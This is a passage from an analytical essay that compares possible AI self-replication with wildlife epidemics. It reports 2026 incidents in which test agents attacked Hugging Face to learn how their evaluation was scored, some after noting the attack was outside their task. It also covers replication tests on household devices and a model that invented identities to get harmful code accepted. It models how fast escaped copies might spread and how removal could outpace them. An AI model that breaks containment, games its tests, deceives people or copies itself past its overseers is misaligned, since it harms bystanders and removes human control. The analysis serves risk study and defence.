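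Those models are now old, and later tests have combined some of the steps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports controlled tests in which agents broke into computers and copied themselves, in one case along a chain of machines in different places. The paper distinguishes between people deliberately releasing such an agent and an agent replicating on its own initiative. Tests in which researchers ask an agent to copy itself are better evidence about the first danger than the second.

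In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported tests of whether models could spread without a data centre by running on cheap household devices. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, installed a working model on all eight simulated devices in a test network in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the tests did not prove a model could spread this way, because GLM-5.2 was far too large for such devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a different model about a hundredth of its size. None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested could complete the process without help from GLM-5.2, so the installed models would probably have spread no further.

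Anthropic also ran a mid-sized model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, writing 1,000 words takes about an hour.

Anthropic projected that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The projection extrapolates beyond the data, and Anthropic had removed some security steps from its tests. An agent on the real internet would also have to survive attempts to remove it.

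### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a shared system where they could leave messages.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

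Hugging Face was a bystander, so the attack partly fits the first premise. But the agents selected it as a target, and some carried on after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, while others refused to take part. Unlike an infection, the attack was deliberate, even though it involved no apparent hostility to Hugging Face.

Breaking into a computer is also different from self-replication. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), contains no case of an agent copying itself to another computer. OpenAI had started the agents, and the attack faded on 12 July after many of their runs ended. In the terms of epidemic models, these agents had no offspring, and their numbers grew only because OpenAI launched more.

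Goals and techniques did spread from agent to agent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt the system by 8 July, without understanding the board's importance, and agents created a new one the same day. This spread is a better parallel to infection than the break-in is, because a shared environment passed harmful behaviour to newcomers, although it still depended on OpenAI to supply them.

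Several other cases came to light that summer, but Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that only the Hugging Face case involved agents breaking out of containment. An outside evaluator had mistakenly given Anthropic's models internet access during tests. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four cases of unauthorised access, all in tests built by the same evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access on purpose, and one of them invented several identities to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code.

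| Case in 2026 | Unauthorised activity outside the test | Working copies that could spread further |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | Yes | None reported |
| Controlled replication tests, May | No | Yes, in a chain of test machines |
| Anthropic's device tests, October | No | No, the large model installed a smaller one |

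No case in the table combines the two. Sourbut (2026) makes the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writing that AI agents have already broken into systems and out of containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

News from November did not change this. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes a system that found and attacked weaknesses without human intervention, but human attackers had set it up, and it was not reported to copy itself. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that a US cabinet member passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might have caused a series of computer failures. Investigators traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem. Blaming AI because the timing fits is the same mistake as blaming Bd for every frog that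 disappears where the fungus occurs.

### A reproduction number for software

The basic reproduction number can be calculated for software too. Suppose each copy of an AI agent lasts 10 days on average before someone removes it, and each day it makes 0.3 copies that keep running and can make copies themselves. The reproduction number is 10 × 0.3, or 3, so 100 copies produce about 300 in the next generation, then 900, then 2,700.

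If defenders remove each copy after 3 days on average, the number of new copies each one makes falls to 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. The same 100 copies then make about 90 more, which make about 81, and the outbreak dies out after roughly 1,000 copies in all. Defenders can therefore end the outbreak without preventing every copy, as long as they remove copies, on average, before each has replaced itself, which at this rate takes three and a third days.

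These figures are invented, and nobody has measured them for an AI agent in the wild. The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long removal might take. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents rebuilt their message board. Transformer reports that detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in each of the summer's cases, and sometimes weeks or months. Removal within three days would have been fast by that standard, although those agents were working inside test systems that their developers were not watching closely.

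A slightly higher copying rate would also change the outcome in the example. If the agent made 0.4 lasting copies a day instead of 0.3, removal after three days would leave a reproduction number of 1.2, and the number of copies would grow.

Fixing the weaknesses that let the agent in would also limit its spread. Patching two-thirds of the vulnerable computers would reduce a reproduction number of 3 to 1, for the same reason that an infection dies out below its host-density threshold. An agent could reverse this by finding a new weakness in the patched computers.

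Neglected devices could act as a reservoir. Suppose defenders remove nine copies in ten after 3 days, but the tenth lasts 100 days because it is on a device that nobody checks. The average copy then lasts 12.7 days. At 0.3 new copies a day, the reproduction number is 3.8, higher than it was before defenders sped up. Anthropic studied household devices partly because their security is usually poor. However, a copy on a slow television box might make far fewer than 0.3 copies a day, which would reduce its contribution.

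An escape can also die out by chance. With a reproduction number of 3, about one escape in three would do so, by the same formula that applies to one infected frog. If ten agents escaped separately, the chance that all ten would die out is about one in 59,000. A single failed escape would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

### People as the dependent species

In this analogy, computers are the hosts, and people are like a species that depends on a host, such as the moths thought to have died out with the chestnut trees they fed on. Disease in one species can harm people indirectly, as Frank's study of bat losses and infant deaths suggests, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Hospitals, water companies and banks depend on computers, so losing many computers at once could kill people even if no agent targeted them.

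The comparison with chestnuts also shows a gap in the argument, because blight kills the tree, while an AI agent can run on a computer without disabling it. Disabling the computer would also stop the agent from copying itself there. Harm is more likely to come from copies using up computing capacity, damage done while breaking in, or people shutting down networks to remove the copies. Any of these could be costly and some could kill people, but none leads directly to extinction.

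People are also more adaptable than an insect that eats only one kind of leaf. They lived without computers until the middle of the twentieth century, and they can run many services by hand for a while. But the world has never fed eight billion people without computers, so this is only partly reassuring.

AI agents depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. If their spread caused long power cuts, most copies would soon stop running. Hardware failure would limit them more slowly. If a fifth of computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 11% would still work after ten years.

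This dependence makes it difficult for a self-replicating agent to keep running after eliminating humanity. It protects much less against a disaster that also shuts down the agents. Pathogens can evolve in ways that destroy the hosts they need. An agent able to plan might avoid that outcome, but competition for computers might still lead a population of agents to it.

The limit would weaken if machines could mine materials, make chips and maintain power stations without people. Those machines would then sustain the agents whatever happened to humans, much as a reservoir host sustains a pathogen. A factory with few workers would not be enough, because it still relies on people elsewhere for parts, fuel and repairs. Today's supply chains are very far from operating without people.

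Most hosts lost to disease had small ranges, such as one mountain ridge in Costa Rica or one gorge in Tanzania. People live on every continent and in very different conditions, so a local disaster cannot reach everyone. But a wide range gives less protection against the loss of something the whole population depends on. When blight killed the chestnuts, living in both Maine and Georgia did little to protect a moth that ate only chestnut leaves. Software can also cross the world in seconds, while the chytrid fungus took years to cross Panama. However, computers differ in their software and settings, so a method of spreading that works on one may fail on another.

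### Planning agents and coordinated defenders

An AI agent can look for new weaknesses, share what it finds and choose which computers to enter, as the July agents did, whereas Bd cannot search for a new way into a resistant frog. An agent might also hide, or pick targets that people find hard to shut down. Infection rates from wildlife disease therefore cannot be used to predict how fast AI agents would spread, and doing so could produce a serious underestimate.

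Harm from an AI that plans is also less like untargeted disease. If an agent disabled a power grid to prevent people from switching it off, the damage would be part of its plan, even if it hated no one. The chytrid fungus is a poor guide to that possibility. Evidence about the goals AI systems acquire in training, and about what they do when people try to stop them, would be much more useful.

Defenders have advantages that frogs lack. Biologists needed about twenty years to identify Bd after it emerged, whereas OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a day after its alert. A company can send a security fix around the world within hours, and the fix protects a computer from that weakness as soon as it is installed. A frog population usually becomes resistant only after many frogs have died. Unlike an extinct species, a computer that has been wiped can also be restored from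 a backup.

People still have to coordinate in practice. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. Many owners of household devices never install updates, and no single authority can switch off every copy of a self-replicating AI.

### How likely is uncontrolled replication?

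Well before these incidents, METR (2024) analysed a "rogue replication" scenario in which AI agents multiply, acquire resources and run on scattered, hidden groups of computers. It judged that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them all down. Yet METR gave less priority to a specific test threshold for replication and more to testing general autonomy and the ability to adapt. This is reasonable, because an agent that can copy files but cannot cope with unexpected problems is unlikely to survive long outside a laboratory.

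Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how successfully variants spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies and armies compete. He also argues that the systems that spread most will tend to be those that gain influence and resources, even at people's expense. No AI would have to escape for this to happen, because people would do much of the copying themselves.

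This fits how pathogens evolve, but identical copies of a model provide no variation for selection to act on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), whether a model could count as alive depends on whether it can produce offspring that reproduce in turn and inherit their differences. Copies could differ through further training or stored notes, so models could meet this condition. People also choose which AI systems to keep, much as they have bred many animals to be useful and docile. Hendrycks replies that competition will push developers to accept riskier systems. That claim is about companies and governments, so invasive pathogens provide no evidence for it.

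The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of such scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think people can control it with familiar tools such as monitoring, limited access and fail-safes. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative and would rather make society more resilient than try to perfect the models.

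The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, though this is probably generous because OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing what had gone wrong. Still, ordinary safeguards appear to work. But nobody had applied them to these tests, and businesses' slow adoption of AI does not protect against an accident inside a laboratory.

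Experts also disagreed about Anthropic's October report. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver thought an AI system spreading without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth studying but said its likelihood was unknown.

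Martin's criticism is fair as a response to the claim of an immediate crisis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's tests do not come close to showing that. They do identify the next development to watch for, a model that is small enough to run on ordinary devices and can install a working copy of itself that can do the same without help.
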